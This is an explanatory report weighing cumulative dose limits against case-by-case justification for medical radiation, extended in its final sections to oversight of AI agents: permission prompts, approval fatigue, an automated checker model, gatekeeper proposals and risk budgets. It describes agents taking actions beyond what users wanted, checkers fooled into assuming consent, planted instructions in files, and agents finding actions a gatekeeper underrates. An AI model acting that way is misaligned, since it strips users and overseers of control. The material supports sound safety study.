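Smith-Bindman and colleagues note that the projected number of cancers is the same whether they count 62 million patients or 93 million scans. This is because they assume that risk rises in proportion to dose, so ten scans add the same expected number of cancers whether one person has all ten or ten similar people have one each.

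### Replies from the critics

In a position statement on imaging risk, AAPM (2023) says there is "no conclusive epidemiological evidence" of harm at the doses of most diagnostic imaging. It accepts a "theoretical bioeffect" at any dose, but considers predictions of cancer too uncertain to have much influence on a justified procedure. AAPM adopted the statement on 16 November 2023, a week after the EPI-CT paper on blood cancers appeared and before the two American papers of 2025. The statement remains in force until the end of 2028.

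The statement is still defensible for adults, because nobody has directly measured their cancer risk from CT. It's harder to defend for children, unless "conclusive" means ruling out all confounding. Martha Linet, an epidemiologist at the US National Cancer Institute, is less sceptical in the expert panel by Frush and colleagues. She cites a review of 26 studies of low-dose radiation that found signs of bias in only four. Without those four, the studies still showed small increases in solid cancers in adults and in leukaemia.

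*Population Studies and Molecular Mechanisms of Human Radioadaptive Capabilities* goes further than AAPM, arguing that very few publications report harm from low doses and that many of these measure cell changes that may be harmless. For example, researchers have treated a rise in DNA breaks as a warning sign, although cells also break DNA when they switch genes on and off. This is a fair criticism of studies that measure only cell markers, but the cohort studies counted cancers and deaths. The paper's title refers to another possibility, that people adapt to radiation. If small doses prepared the body to repair later damage, a long history of scans would make the next one safer. The slight downward curve in INWORKS could reflect such adaptation, chance, or errors in the old badge readings.

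AAPM's doubts about cancer risk are in slight tension with its advice to ignore past dose. The advice follows if risk rises in a straight line with dose, or if CT causes no cancer at all, but not if risk begins only above some threshold of lifetime dose, because earlier scans would then bring a patient closer to it. AAPM doesn't propose such a threshold, and the studies of workers and children show no range of low doses over which risk stays flat, though their estimates for the very lowest doses are imprecise.

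### The US review of the linear model

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to reconsider its reliance on the linear model and ALARA. According to AIP, the order said the existing approach lacked a "sound scientific basis". Pillsbury reported that it also asked the agency to consider adopting "determinate radiation limits".

The NRC's July 2026 proposal keeps the linear model but applies it more narrowly, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig in *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules*. Fortune (2026) reported that nuclear sites would replace ALARA with a graded approach, in which measures become stricter as workers' doses near the limits. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, objects that the agency confirmed the science behind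 the model while removing the principle built on it.

The rule was still pending when *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) covered it, a few days before the 31 August 2026 deadline for public comments. Speakers at a meeting reported by AIP expected final rules in November. The review concerns workers and the public. Even if the NRC had replaced the linear model with a threshold, doctors would still have had to ask whether the threshold applied to a single scan, a year or a lifetime.

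### Skin dose in X-ray-guided procedures

For tissue reactions, unlike cancer, past dose clearly can make the next exposure more harmful. Doctors who open a blocked artery or repair an aneurysm from inside the vessel often guide their instruments by fluoroscopy, a live X-ray image. In a long procedure, the beam may enter through the same patch of skin for an hour or more. Skin can redden briefly after about 2 gray (Gy) in one session, and more than about 15 Gy can leave a wound that needs surgery. A CT scan usually gives the skin a few hundredths of a gray at most.

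The outer skin renews itself from a layer of dividing cells at its base. Radiation kills some of these cells, and the survivors need weeks to restore the layer. A second dose before then leaves fewer survivors, and if too few remain, the skin breaks down. AAPM's exception for skin dose from the previous two or three months reflects this recovery time. Deeper tissue heals more slowly, and after a severe injury it may never fully recover.

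Suppose a first attempt to open a patient's artery fails after giving 4 Gy to one area of the back, and doctors expect a second attempt to give another 4 Gy. On skin that hasn't been exposed, the second dose might cause temporary redness and some hair loss. If the same skin receives it three weeks after the first, the total would approach 8 Gy and the injury could be much more serious. The doctors can wait a few months or rotate the X-ray tube so that the beam enters through different skin. In the expert panel, Jenia Vassileva of the IAEA gives timing the next procedure and watching for injuries afterwards as reasons to know the cumulative skin dose.

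Hospitals use dose thresholds to decide which patients need this follow-up. The US National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements suggested in 2010 that they follow up any patient who receives 3 Gy to the most exposed skin, or 5 Gy at a reference point near where the skin would be. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, long treated more than 15 Gy to a single area as a serious event that required review. Its later definition depends on permanent injury and poor practice instead of dose. Doctors don't have to stop a procedure when the dose reaches any of these levels, because the treatment can be worth a skin wound, as it is when they are opening an artery during a heart attack.

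Repeated CT can raise a similar issue for the lens of the eye. The ICRP puts the threshold for cataracts at about 0.5 Gy, even if a person receives the dose over many years. A head CT that includes the eyes may give the lens around 50 mGy, so ten could reach the threshold. A doctor planning a long series of head scans therefore has a reason to add up the lens dose, and can often angle the scan to avoid the eyes.

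### Radiotherapy near the spinal cord

Radiotherapy has the strictest cumulative tolerances in medicine because tumours often lie close to vital organs. Too much radiation to the spinal cord can cause myelopathy, a form of nerve damage that leads to numbness, weakness or paralysis, usually months or years after treatment. In a widely used 2010 review, Kirkpatrick and colleagues estimated that when the full width of the cord receives 2 Gy a day, the risk of myelopathy is 0.2% after a total of 50 Gy, 6% after 60 Gy and 50% after about 69 Gy.

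The risk added by each further dose therefore depends almost entirely on the earlier dose. The first 50 Gy adds 0.2 percentage points, the next 10 Gy adds about 6, and the 9 Gy after that adds 44. An oncologist who assessed each day's 2 Gy as if the patient had received no earlier radiation would miss nearly all the risk.

The rise is steep partly because the cord can lose some cells and still work, until too few remain to maintain its nerve fibres and blood vessels. Signals to the legs pass along the whole length of the cord, so destroying one short segment can paralyse everything below it. But if radiation destroys one part of the liver, the rest can take over.

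Doctors can't simply add up the grays from different courses of treatment, because the quadratic term matters much more for the cord than it seems to for cancer. A few large doses do more damage than many small ones with the same total, since cells have less chance to repair themselves. The usual conversion to an equivalent dose in 2 Gy fractions, for a total dose D in fractions of size d, is:

EQD2 = D × (d + 2) ÷ (2 + 2)

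The 2 Gy added in each bracket is a common estimate of the cord's sensitivity to fraction size. By this formula, a single 8 Gy dose counts as 8 × 10 ÷ 4 = 20 Gy.

The spinal cord also recovers slowly between courses. Kirkpatrick and colleagues concluded from animal and human data that its tolerance rises by at least 25% within six months of a first treatment. Oncologists often allow for this by discounting part of the earlier dose, although they don't know how much a particular patient has recovered.

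For example, suppose a patient's spinal cord received the equivalent of 45 Gy two years ago, and the cancer has now returned in the spine. If the cord has recovered from a quarter of that dose, about 34 Gy still counts, and a planning tolerance of 50 Gy leaves room for 16 Gy more. A single 8 Gy treatment, which counts as 20 Gy, would bring the total to about 54 Gy. On the estimates above, the risk of myelopathy would be between 0.2% and 6%. If the cord had not recovered at all, the total would be 65 Gy and the risk between 6% and 50%.

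The oncologist may still recommend the treatment. If the tumour is pressing on the cord and surgery isn't possible, the patient could be unable to walk within days. Radiation damage would probably take months to appear, and a patient with advanced cancer may not live that long. The tolerance is an estimate of the dose at which harm becomes likely, and the patient can reasonably accept that harm to avoid a worse one. The 8 Gy would be much harder to justify for someone with the same dose history whose tumour was small, painless and growing slowly.

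## Whether case-by-case justification works in practice

The exemption from dose limits protects patients only if doctors check that each scan will do more good than harm. Researchers use clinical audits to investigate whether they do. In these audits, reviewers judge what doctors did against a written standard, which for CT is usually a set of referral guidelines.

### How many scans fall short of the guidelines

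Singer, Saban and colleagues (2024) made the widest comparison between countries in *Computed tomography referral guidelines adherence in Europe*. They audited 6,734 CT referrals from one or two working days in 2022 at 125 centres in seven countries. Two radiologists from another part of the same country scored each referral from 1 to 9, using a program that contains the European Society of Radiology's guidelines for more than 2,300 clinical situations. A third radiologist settled disagreements. A score of 7 to 9 meant that CT was fully appropriate, 4 to 6 partially appropriate, and 1 to 3 inappropriate.

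On average, 75% of the scored referrals were fully appropriate and 8.2% were inappropriate. Some referrals gave too little clinical information to be scored. The last column of the table, calculated from the audit's counts, includes these among the scans not shown to be justified.

| Country | Fully appropriate, of scored referrals | Referrals without a score | Fully appropriate, of scored and unscored referrals |
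|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 86% | 2% | 84% |
| Finland | 79% | 0.3% | 79% |
| Slovenia | 79% | 27% | 59% |
| Belgium | 76% | 1% | 76% |
| Hungary | 76% | 8% | 69% |
| Estonia | 69% | 6% | 65% |
| Greece | 58% | 21% | 45% |

Slovenia drops from near the top to second from last. Its figure may make it look a little worse than it should, because the auditors there couldn't separate referrals that gave no reason from those whose reason was missing from the program.

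Singer and colleagues conclude that a quarter of the scans were not justified. That probably exaggerates the waste among scored referrals, since two-thirds of that quarter received a middling score. In 89% of the cases that scored below 7, the reviewers named a different examination, so most of those patients needed imaging of some kind. MRI was the most common replacement in four of the countries, but the reviewers sometimes preferred another type of CT. The reviewers also judged only the written referral, which may have left out a good reason for the scan.

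Reviewers often disagree about the same referral. In Greece, one radiologist judged the scan appropriate and the other inappropriate in 14% of cases, compared with 3% in Estonia and Finland. *Machine learning and deep learning for classifying the justification of brain CT* includes an audit of 2,958 brain scans at three sites, where the first two reviewers disagreed on 32%. After more reviewers settled these cases, 8.1% of the scans were unjustified, close to the European average. Unjustified scans were typically requested for dizziness, tinnitus or a long-standing headache with no new features.

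Results from smaller audits vary widely. Singer and colleagues cite appropriateness rates of 61% in Luxembourg and 63% in Sweden. In *Ensuring Justification for Head CT Scans in Patients With Head Injuries*, Al-Hilfi (2025) found that 77% of 144 requests at a Baghdad teaching hospital in January 2025 did not meet British guidelines. Because that audit covers one month at one hospital, it is weak evidence about CT elsewhere.

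A justified scan can still use too much radiation. In abdominal CT, the scanner may pass over the patient several times as an injected dye spreads through the body, and each pass, or phase, adds to the dose. *Ionizing Radiation in Abdominal CT*, an older American study, reviewed 500 examinations that other hospitals had sent to specialists for a second reading. American College of Radiology criteria did not support 36% of the phases, and 53% of patients had at least one unsupported phase. Patients received an average of 25.8 mSv. If each phase gave a similar dose, about 9 mSv of that was unnecessary, nearly as much as a typical CT of the abdomen and pelvis.

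### Scans of high-dose patients without cancer

A legal cap would affect only patients with high cumulative doses, so their scans matter more here than the average patient's. The most direct evidence comes from an American academic hospital included in the review by Vassileva and Holmberg. At that hospital, 8,952 patients received at least 100 mSv from CT over five years. About 10% of them did not have cancer, and 123 of those without cancer were 40 or younger, with decades in which a radiation-induced cancer could appear.

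Researchers at the hospital scored these younger patients' scans with decision-support software, on the same 1-to-9 scale that the European auditors used.

| Guideline score | Share of CTs |
|---|---|
| Usually appropriate (7–9) | 27% |
| May or may not be appropriate (4–6) | 38% |
| Usually not appropriate (1–3) | 2% |
| No score available | 33% |

A cap that blocked 100 of these scans at random would have stopped about 27 that the guidelines supported and 2 that they advised against. An actual cap stops whichever scans come last, and these may be less useful than the earlier ones, but there is no evidence in the data that most of them would have been unnecessary. Doctors also followed specialist societies' guidelines in at least 87.5% of the cases where they existed.

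The scores don't show that the scans were necessary either. Most scans fell into the middle category or had no score, largely because guidelines cover a patient's first diagnosis and rarely specify how often to repeat a scan, so reviewers have to set their own rule. For example, *Long Term Evaluation of Quantitative Cumulative Irradiation in Patients Suffering from ILDs*, a study of people with chronic lung disease, counted a repeat chest CT as justified only if the patient had got worse, lung function had dropped or doctors were monitoring a cancer. A more lenient reviewer could reasonably accept many of the routine checks that this rule excluded.

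The IAEA's proposal to plan a whole series of scans could fill some of this gap. But more than half of the younger patients' CTs were not for following up their main chronic disease, so a schedule for that disease would not have included them.

Other studies have found signs of waste among patients who have many scans. Vassileva and Holmberg describe one in which the number of CTs per trauma patient doubled over six years, although injuries were no more severe and deaths did not fall. Another concluded that lymphoma patients had more imaging than guidelines recommended. A cap would not be a good way to remove this waste, because a trauma patient might have three unnecessary scans in the first week and then reach the cap just as an infection made a fourth one urgent.

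### Why doctors order scans that guidelines don't support

In many places, nobody reliably checks a CT request before the scan. *Justification of CT practices across Europe* surveyed radiation authorities and radiology societies in 30 countries. Only 47% of respondents said a medical practitioner justifies each CT in advance, and 13% said doctors use referral guidelines daily.

Some referrers don't know the guidelines or the doses. In the European audit, 53% of family doctors' referrals in Belgium were fully appropriate, compared with 80% of specialists' referrals. Specialists also did better in Denmark and Slovenia, but by smaller margins. In a 2004 survey at an American hospital, Lee and colleagues found that most emergency doctors and radiologists couldn't accurately estimate a CT's dose relative to a chest X-ray's. A doctor who thinks the two doses are similar has little reason to ask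 whether an X-ray would be enough.

Doctors may also be unable to see earlier scans. The IAEA notes that international standards require them to consider a patient's previous procedures each time, but that they have few effective ways to do so. In the United States, hospitals usually keep the radiologist's written report in the patient's electronic record but the images in a separate system. A federal request for information in January 2026 listed the resulting problems, including reliance on discs and other portable media, according to the National Law Review's *Diagnostic Imaging Interoperability RFI Shines a Spotlight* (2026). A surgeon who can read the report but can't open the images may order the scan again. Scans may also be repeated because the earlier images are too poor to use, according to *Radiation exposure in recurrent medical imaging*.

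Fear of lawsuits also encourages doctors to order scans, because a patient can sue over a missed brain haemorrhage but can hardly ever prove that a particular scan caused a cancer 20 years later. *Evaluating head CT referral quality and appropriateness in an Italian emergency department* attributes the growth in CT use partly to this defensive medicine and partly to better technology. Head CT referrals to the hospital's radiology department rose 2.4-fold between 2008 and 2023.

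Payment may also affect which scans are approved, because a clinic paid per scan loses money when it turns one down. In Greece, 50% of scored referrals at private centres were fully appropriate, compared with 72% at public ones. Singer and colleagues suggest that private centres may approve scans to avoid losing patients. But they didn't separate the effect of ownership from differences in the patients treated. Outpatients' scans in Greece scored far worse than inpatients' (40% against 82%), and private centres may see more outpatients.

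Sometimes the guideline's preferred test isn't available. If a patient would wait three months for an MRI, a CT tomorrow could be the better choice, even though an auditor would count it as a departure from the guideline.

### Decision support, audits and shared images

Decision-support software scores the doctor's reason for a scan against guidelines and suggests an alternative if the score is low. *Evaluating the Accuracy and Impact of the ESR-iGuide Decision Support Tool* ran 300 past referrals through the program used in the European audit. The program rated 70% of them appropriate, while expert reviewers rated 67% appropriate. Despite the similar totals, the program and the experts may have approved different scans, and a test on past referrals can't show whether doctors would take the program's advice.

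Two American studies measured how doctors responded to advice from decision-support software. In a Medicare demonstration project, the share of rated orders that were appropriate rose from 74% to 81%, but the software found no relevant guideline for about two-thirds of all orders (Timbie and colleagues, 2015). In a randomised trial with 3,511 clinicians, orders of the kinds that the software flagged as likely to be inappropriate fell by 6%, but the total number of expensive scans did not change detectably (Doyle and colleagues, 2019). Decision support seems to help a little, mostly where clear guidelines already exist.

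Audits can also lead hospitals to improve, though it is hard to tell how much of the improvement they cause. *Improvement in paediatric CT use and justification* reports progress at one hospital, where researchers checked every children's CT from 2017 and 2022 against referral guidance. Without a comparison hospital, they couldn't rule out that the progress came from a general trend towards MRI and ultrasound for children. The European auditors have published their method so that other countries can repeat the audit, according to the European Society of Radiology's *EU-JUST-CT project concluded successfully with EC Radiation Protection Series publication*.

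The evidence for sharing images is somewhat stronger. Aaron Sodickson and colleagues studied patients who arrived at a Boston emergency department in 2009 with scans on a disc from another hospital. Patients whose images loaded went on to have about a sixth fewer CTs than those whose images did not. Whether a disc loads has little to do with how ill the patient is, so most of the difference probably came from doctors seeing the images, and they didn't need a dose total to avoid those scans.

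### Two American programmes that remain voluntary or suspended

In 2014 the US Congress told Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, to require doctors to consult appropriate use criteria through approved decision-support software before ordering CT, MRI and similar scans. The requirement was due to start in 2017, but technical problems repeatedly delayed it. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, paused the criteria programme for re-evaluation and rescinded its regulations from 1 January 2024, according to the agency's *Appropriate Use Criteria Program*.

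A bill called the ROOT Act would revive the AUC programme. The American Society of Nuclear Cardiology (ASNC), which spent more than ten years calling for the original programme's repeal, opposes the Senate version, according to its *Senate bill pushes to restart AUC program requirements*. House members included the proposal in the Patients First Act, a wider reform of Medicare payments introduced on 15 July 2026 as H.R. 9693 (Ripon Advance, *Joyce, Murphy join bipartisan group to unveil reform bill*, 2026).

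The ACR, whose criteria underlie much of this software, supports the bill. Imaging Technology News (2026) reports that the bill is projected to save Medicare about $2 billion and patients $1.5 billion over ten years. AHRA's *Will Congress revive appropriate use criteria this year* (2026) pointed out that the Congressional Budget Office, which makes the official estimates, had not yet published one. The projection looks optimistic because decision support did not measurably reduce the number of expensive scans in the trial by Doyle and colleagues.

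Medicare also has a quality measure for excessive CT dose. It is the share of adults' scans, across 18 categories of examination, that exceed a threshold for either radiation dose or image noise, according to Radiology Business' *Medicare proposal eliminates plan to make CT radiation-related quality measure mandatory*. Noise is graininess from using too little radiation, so a hospital can't improve its result just by lowering the dose.

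Hospital outpatient departments were due to start compulsory reporting in 2027. CMS proposed keeping reporting voluntary after complaints that it would require complex software connections, as AAPM's *CMS Proposes Voluntary Reporting of the Excessive Radiation Quality Measure* explains. The final rule, published in November 2025, keeps it voluntary from 2027 onward. eCQI Resource Center's *Required and Voluntary eCQM Updates* lists it as voluntary for 2026 too.

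### Different doses for the same examination

The dose a patient receives from a CT scan depends heavily on where the scan is done. In 2019 a team led by Rebecca Smith-Bindman published a comparison of two million CTs at 151 institutions in seven countries. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found that the average dose for an abdominal CT ranged from 7.0 mSv in one country to 25.7 mSv in another. Most of this variation came from how staff chose to use the scanners, and little of it from the make of scanner.

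At those averages, ten abdominal CTs would give a patient 70 mSv in the first country and 257 mSv in the second. Under a 100 mSv cap, a patient in the first country could have all ten scans, but a patient in the second could have only three, even if both had the same illness and the same need for scans.

The 2026 European study of recurrent imaging shows a similar contrast between individual facilities. Patients at one facility averaged 2.6 CT examinations over three years and had a median cumulative dose of 5.2 mSv. Patients at another averaged 1.4 examinations but had a median dose of 22.1 mSv. Brambilla and colleagues didn't adjust for the part of the body scanned, so the first facility may just have done more head CTs, which give a low effective dose.

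Diagnostic reference levels, which prompt a hospital to review unusually high doses, are meant to reduce such differences. In the United Kingdom, the reference values for common X-ray examinations roughly halved between the mid-1980s and 2005. Better equipment must account for some of this drop, and there was no similar country without reference levels to compare against.

Smith-Bindman's team later tested feedback in a randomised trial at 100 facilities. Sending a facility a comparison of its CT doses with those of others had little effect by itself. Adding specific advice and meetings with other facilities lowered doses more. Staff could lower doses without turning away any patient or knowing anyone's cumulative dose.

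### What doctors do with a dose history

Pandharipande, Eisenberg and colleagues published the best-known experiment on dose histories in 2013. They asked radiologists at three American academic hospitals to recommend imaging for a hypothetical patient who had already had many CTs. Of the 322 who replied, 92% took the risk from the earlier scans into account. Yet 61% said they accepted the linear no-threshold model, under which that risk should make no difference to the next scan. Only 4% understood what the model implied for this patient.

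The result supports the American societies' fear that doctors will misuse a running total. It also qualifies Ioannis Sechopoulos's claim, in the expert panel by Frush and colleagues, that even doctors who understand the risk change their recommendations. Hardly anyone in this survey understood the risk, so better teaching might help. The survey is also limited because it asked radiologists, while referring doctors order most scans, and because doctors may be more cautious about radiation when answering a survey than when faced with a patient in pain.

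According to Health Imaging's *Will access to rad dose histories lead to illogical decisions?*, Eisenberg and colleagues call it obvious in their paper on the sunk-cost fallacy that a dose history could help doctors avoid duplicate CTs.

In the surveys that Vassileva cites, most patients and referring doctors saw value in an exposure history, but the surveys don't show how well doctors would use one. The radiologists who treated the risk from past scans as a reason against the next scan may well have thought the history was helping them.

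Patients' reactions are even less certain. In Radiology Today, Cynthia McCollough of the Mayo Clinic says some of her patients refused scans, including ones needed to plan surgery, after seeing headlines about CT and cancer. Mark Supanich, a physicist at Rush University Medical Center, has seen patients cancel follow-up scans for the same reason. These patients were reacting to news about CT in general, and neither physicist says how many there were. Seeing their own cumulative dose might frighten more patients, or reassure those whose dose was small.

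### A trial that could settle the question

A trial would have to separate the effect of seeing the cumulative dose from the effect of knowing about earlier scans. Suppose a doctor at one of a group of hospitals requested a CT for a patient who had received at least 50 mSv in the past five years. The ordering software would save the request, then show the images and reports from the patient's earlier scans. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, would also see the cumulative dose. The doctor could then confirm, change or cancel the request.

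Randomising doctors would work better than randomising patients. A doctor who saw totals for some patients might start estimating them for the rest.

The trial could not rely on counting deaths, because the difference would be too small for a trial of realistic size to detect among patients who are often seriously ill. At the ICRP's rounded estimate of a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, cancelling 2,000 scans of 10 mSv each would prevent about one fatal cancer, probably decades later. Showing the dose would therefore do net harm if those cancellations led to more than one death from a missed or late diagnosis.

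Researchers could instead count delayed diagnoses and patient refusals, and ask a panel to review every request that a doctor changed or cancelled. The panel would see the patient's record but not which version of the screen the doctor used. If the doctors who saw totals mostly dropped scans that the panel considered unnecessary, hospitals would have a good reason to display the totals. If they dropped more scans that the panel considered necessary, the American societies would have the evidence that their joint statement lacked.

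The panel would need clearer rules than most auditors have had. When two reviewers disagree on a third of brain CTs, their disagreement could easily hide a modest effect. Specialists would first have to agree on how often a patient with a condition like Crohn's disease or kidney stones should have a repeat scan, and many conditions have no such guideline.

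## How the actions of AI agents are approved and limited

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, defines an AI agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling other software or sending messages. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, but an agent may take hundreds of steps in response to one request. If a shop owner asks an agent to fix a fault in the shop's website, it might read the site's files, edit some of them, install missing software, run tests and publish the new version.

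The shop owner can control those steps through case-by-case approval or a cumulative budget. Under case-by-case approval, a person or a program judges each action on its own expected benefit and risk before the agent takes it. A cumulative budget sets a fixed limit on the total risk or quantity of actions, and the agent must stop there unless a new decision lets it continue. For example, the owner could review each command before it runs, or let the agent spend up to $5 and then stop.

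Most actions by AI agents do no lasting damage. Anthropic had its model Claude rate almost a million actions by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. Some ratings may be wrong, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from checking them against the underlying records.

### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

The simplest tool for case-by-case approval is the permission prompt, a message that shows the agent's next action and waits for the user to accept or reject it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long showed one by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When Claude Code presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected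 it 39% of the time.

Most commands are harmless, so a 97% acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless. A better measure is how many dangerous commands they catch. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in a practice environment without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% among testers who saw it early in a session and about 5% among those who saw it after 50 or more prompts.

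The testers weren't risking their own work, so they may have been less careful than programmers who were. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace the prompts with an automated checker. But low stakes can't easily explain why testers did worse after more prompts, a decline Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

Many users turn off some or all of the approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that allowed some commands to run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. In the earlier study of autonomy, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used the product 750 times did so in over 40%.

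Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but users who approve less in advance may also have more mistakes to correct afterwards.

### Automated checkers

An automated checker decides on actions in the user's place. Anthropic's version, auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the user's project, because the user can review and reverse them. A second AI model checks everything else.

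The check has two stages. First, a checker model makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it evaluates the action again, reasoning step by step. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous. It also doesn't receive the web pages or files the agent has read, since an attacker could have planted instructions there.

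In early tests on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the second stage cut the share of harmless actions that the checker blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But in a set of 52 cases where an agent had gone further than its user wanted, it raised the share of dangerous actions that the checker missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

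In the August experiment, the checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. The table shows how often the two agreed.

| | Tester rejected the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Checker blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Checker allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

The checker alone would have let through 116 of the 1,053 commands, or 11%. If a tester had also reviewed everything the checker allowed, 110 would still have gone through. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the checker blocked but only 5% of those it missed. The two tended to overlook the same commands, which limits how much a second reviewer can add.

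Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

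### Checking outputs against a safety specification

A checker like Anthropic's relies on an AI model's judgement, which isn't guaranteed to be correct. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a stricter gatekeeper with three parts. A world model describes mathematically what an AI system's output would do. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the output meets the specification, or at least bounds the probability that it doesn't. The gatekeeper can check each output without anyone understanding how the AI system produced it.

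One example is an AI system that translates a program from one language to another. The specification requires the new program to behave exactly like the old one and to be free of certain security flaws. The world model covers the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. If the verifier finds a proof that the translation meets the specification, the translation is safe to use within those assumptions.

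Specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder, because whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A simpler rule, such as a list of banned phrases, might work only until an AI system found harmful answers that avoided them. Critics also object that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair point, but the assumptions can still be false.

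*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) addresses uncertainty about the world model. Its proposed gatekeeper would consider many theories of how the world works and weight each by how well it fits the evidence so far. Suppose there are three theories and the gatekeeper must block any action with more than a 2% chance of harm.

| Theory | Weight | Chance that the action does harm |
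|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 0.5% |
| C | 10% | 8% |

The weighted average is about 1%, so a gatekeeper that used the average would allow the action. But if theory C is true, the risk is four times the limit. The safer method is to discard theories that are too unlikely and use the highest risk estimate among the rest. A theory is kept if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every more likely theory. If α is 0.05, the gatekeeper keeps theory C and blocks the action. Raising α to 0.2 excludes theory C, which leaves 0.5% as the highest estimate, so the gatekeeper allows the action.

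Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is small enough and the true theory is among those considered, the highest remaining estimate will, with a chosen probability, never fall below the true risk. The drawback is excessive caution. In their simulation, an agent chose repeatedly among ten options, any of which could "explode" and end the run. With a low α, the gatekeeper blocked almost every choice, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With α near 1, it blocked few choices and explosions were frequent.

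The method isn't ready for real agents. Nobody knows how to calculate the weights efficiently for realistic theories or how to turn a written description of harm into probabilities. The agent might also learn to find actions whose risk the gatekeeper underestimates.

### How small risks add up

In the same simulation, a gatekeeper that knew the true risks still allowed many explosions when its limit was 10% per action. A run could last 25 steps, and 25 actions with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of at least one explosion. If each of n actions has an independent probability p of doing harm, the chance of at least one harm is:

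1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A much stricter gatekeeper might allow only actions with a risk of at most 1 in 100,000. The table assumes every action carries exactly that risk.

| Number of actions | Chance of at least one harm | Expected number of harms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

Each of the 100,000 actions passes the test, yet together they are more likely than not to cause harm. To keep the total chance of harm below 1%, the limit for each action would have to be about 1 in 10 million. Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to their world model. If the probability that the model is wrong at each step is at most ε, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

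Assuming that actions fail independently is a strong assumption when the same model takes all of them. An agent that misunderstands an instruction may repeat the mistake in a thousand files, and copies of a checker that run on the same model tend to miss the same errors. The next table keeps the risk per action at 1 in 100,000 but assumes that some or all of the 100,000 actions fail together.

| How failures occur | Chance of any harm | Harmful actions in each failure | Expected number of harms |
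|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 63% | 1 | 1 |
| In groups of 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 |
| All together | 0.001% | 100,000 | 1 |

This kind of correlation leaves the expected number of harms the same but concentrates them in fewer, much larger episodes. A company may find it easy to correct a thousand small errors one at a time over a year, but it may be unable to recover if an agent makes all of them in one afternoon.

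Bengio and colleagues proved a bound that includes both kinds of risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the gatekeeper has discarded the true theory at some point, and that if it hasn't, it allows no action with a risk above 1 in 100,000. Over 1,000 actions, the chance of any harm is at most 1% + 1,000 × 0.001%, or 2%. The initial 1% doesn't grow with the number of actions, because it comes from a single mistake that affects them all. If the gatekeeper makes that mistake, though, it may underestimate the danger of many actions.

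Backup checks are also less effective when checkers tend to miss the same actions. If two checkers each miss 1 dangerous action in 100, together they would miss 1 in 10,000 if their errors were independent, but 1 in 100 if they always missed the same actions.

### Constrained decision processes

If small risks add up, one remedy is to limit their total. Engineers have a standard mathematical form for this, the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book of almost the same name. At each step t, the agent's action brings a reward r and a cost c. The aim is to find the way of acting that gives the greatest expected reward while expected cost stays under a ceiling B:

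maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ B

Suppose an agent has to move three databases to new servers. For each database, it can use a slow, safe method or a faster one that might cause an outage. The company limits the whole job to 0.03 expected outages.

| Database | Hours saved by the fast method | Expected outages | Hours saved per expected outage |
|---|---|---|---|
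| Customers | 6 | 0.01 | 600 |
| Orders | 5 | 0.02 | 250 |
| Archive | 2 | 0.02 | 100 |

The best plan is to use the fast method for the customer and order databases, which saves 11 hours and uses the whole budget. A rule that only capped each action at 0.02 expected outages would approve the fast method for all three databases, for a total of 0.05.

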